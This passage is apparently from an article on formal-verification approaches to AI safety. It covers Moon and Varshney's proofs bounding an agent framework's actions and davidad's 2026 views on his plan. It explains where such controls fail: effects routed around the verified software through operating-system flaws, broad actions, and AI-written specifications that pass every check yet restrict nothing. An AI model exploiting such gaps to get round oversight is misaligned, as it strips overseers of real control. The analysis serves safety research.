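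- Every step of the detailed model matches a step of the simple model with the same action, and whenever the simple step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies the corresponding one.

Every run of the detailed model then satisfies the policy, because each of its steps matches a safe step of the simple model. This is the simulation argument used earlier for coarse and detailed models, with no restrictions on the AI system's choices.

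A similar boundary would work in the workshop. Suppose simple software stands between the AI system and the vent. It reads the gas level once a minute and replaces "shut" with "open" whenever the reading is 20 ppm or more. With an accurate sensor, the gas never passes 30 ppm, whatever the AI system requests. The boundary proof shows only that no "shut" command gets through when the reading is 20 ppm or more. The engineers still need their model of the room to conclude anything about the air.

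Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a small framework, with four types of action. They proved that the framework reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The table shows what this kind of boundary can express.

| Requirement | Can the boundary's variables express it? |
|---|---|
| Never read a file outside the chosen folder | Yes, because the file's location is part of the action |
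| Never call a tool that is not on the approved list | Yes, because the tool's name is part of the action |
| Never pay more than £100 | Yes, if the amount is part of the action |
| Never send a misleading message | No, because this depends on what the message means and what is true |
| Never use an approved tool to injure somebody | No, unless a world model connects the tool to its effects |

The guarantee is strongest when the framework offers only a few narrow actions. If it offers "run any command", the proof establishes almost nothing about what the AI system can do with that action. Even when the permitted actions are narrow, a more capable system could still find more harmful uses for them.

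The proof also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified software. A flaw in the operating system or hardware could let an effect bypass that software. Moon and Varshney cite a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had existed for nearly a decade, and they recommend combining their method with other forms of isolation.

### A specification that passed every check

Moon and Varshney also had language models write the formal models, specifications and proofs, which gives some direct evidence about AI-written models. The system that wrote the safety conditions could not see the software's code. This barrier was meant to prevent it from simply describing what the code already did. Before the final proof, each specification had to pass three checks:

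- The text had to be well formed.
- The proof had to fail when its main supporting condition was removed.
- The proof had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible mistake.

The team did four runs on two workflows and also tried the method without the barrier for comparison. Every specification passed all three checks, and the verifier accepted every final proof.

One workflow read files, and the safety-condition template had suitable variables for this. The other workflow retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template lacked variables for some of what it did. With the barrier, the language model used the template's variables as stand-ins for the missing ones. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and left a variable empty. The safety condition about that variable was then true in every state, so the proof succeeded without restricting anything.

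The language model was in effect translating between two ontologies, and each of its solutions could mislead an auditor. A stand-in keeps the safety condition meaningful, but its name no longer describes what it represents. If the variable is empty, its name is right but the condition protects nobody. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every safety condition applies to something that can occur, which would catch the empty variable but not a badly chosen stand-in. Four runs are too few to estimate how often such errors happen, but they show that a specification can pass several formal checks and still fail to serve its purpose.

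### Davidad's position in 2026

In a comment on his 2023 list, davidad put the chance that his plan would work in time at about 30 per cent. By 2026 he had given up its political premise that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI in this way. He told The Cognitive Revolution that China's effort to make its own advanced chips had made a general slowdown unrealistic. He now expects both rogue AI systems and many well-behaved ones, and wants the well-behaved ones to use formal proofs to cooperate.

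He still considers the technical approach feasible and wants world models whose assumptions are explicit and readable. A proof could include neural networks if it bounds their errors. For example, a network might propose a solution to the equations for airflow in a room. A checker can then calculate how closely the solution satisfies the equations, and nobody needs to understand how the network found it. The avoidance argument is most convincing in cases like this, because people wrote the equations and already know what their terms mean.

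There is still little practical evidence for the larger plan. About two years after Kolly and Segerie published their explanation, one of them reviewed the project and gave the complete lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such approaches more widely to policymakers. In 2026 davidad said that the work on world models was still almost all theory, with useful tools expected at the end of 2027.

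He also limits his claim to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. One of his examples is an automated factory that makes protective equipment against a pandemic. Engineers would prove that the factory's robots make masks and nothing else. They would not try to prove that a particular genetic sequence is harmless, because that would require a model of how it affects the body.
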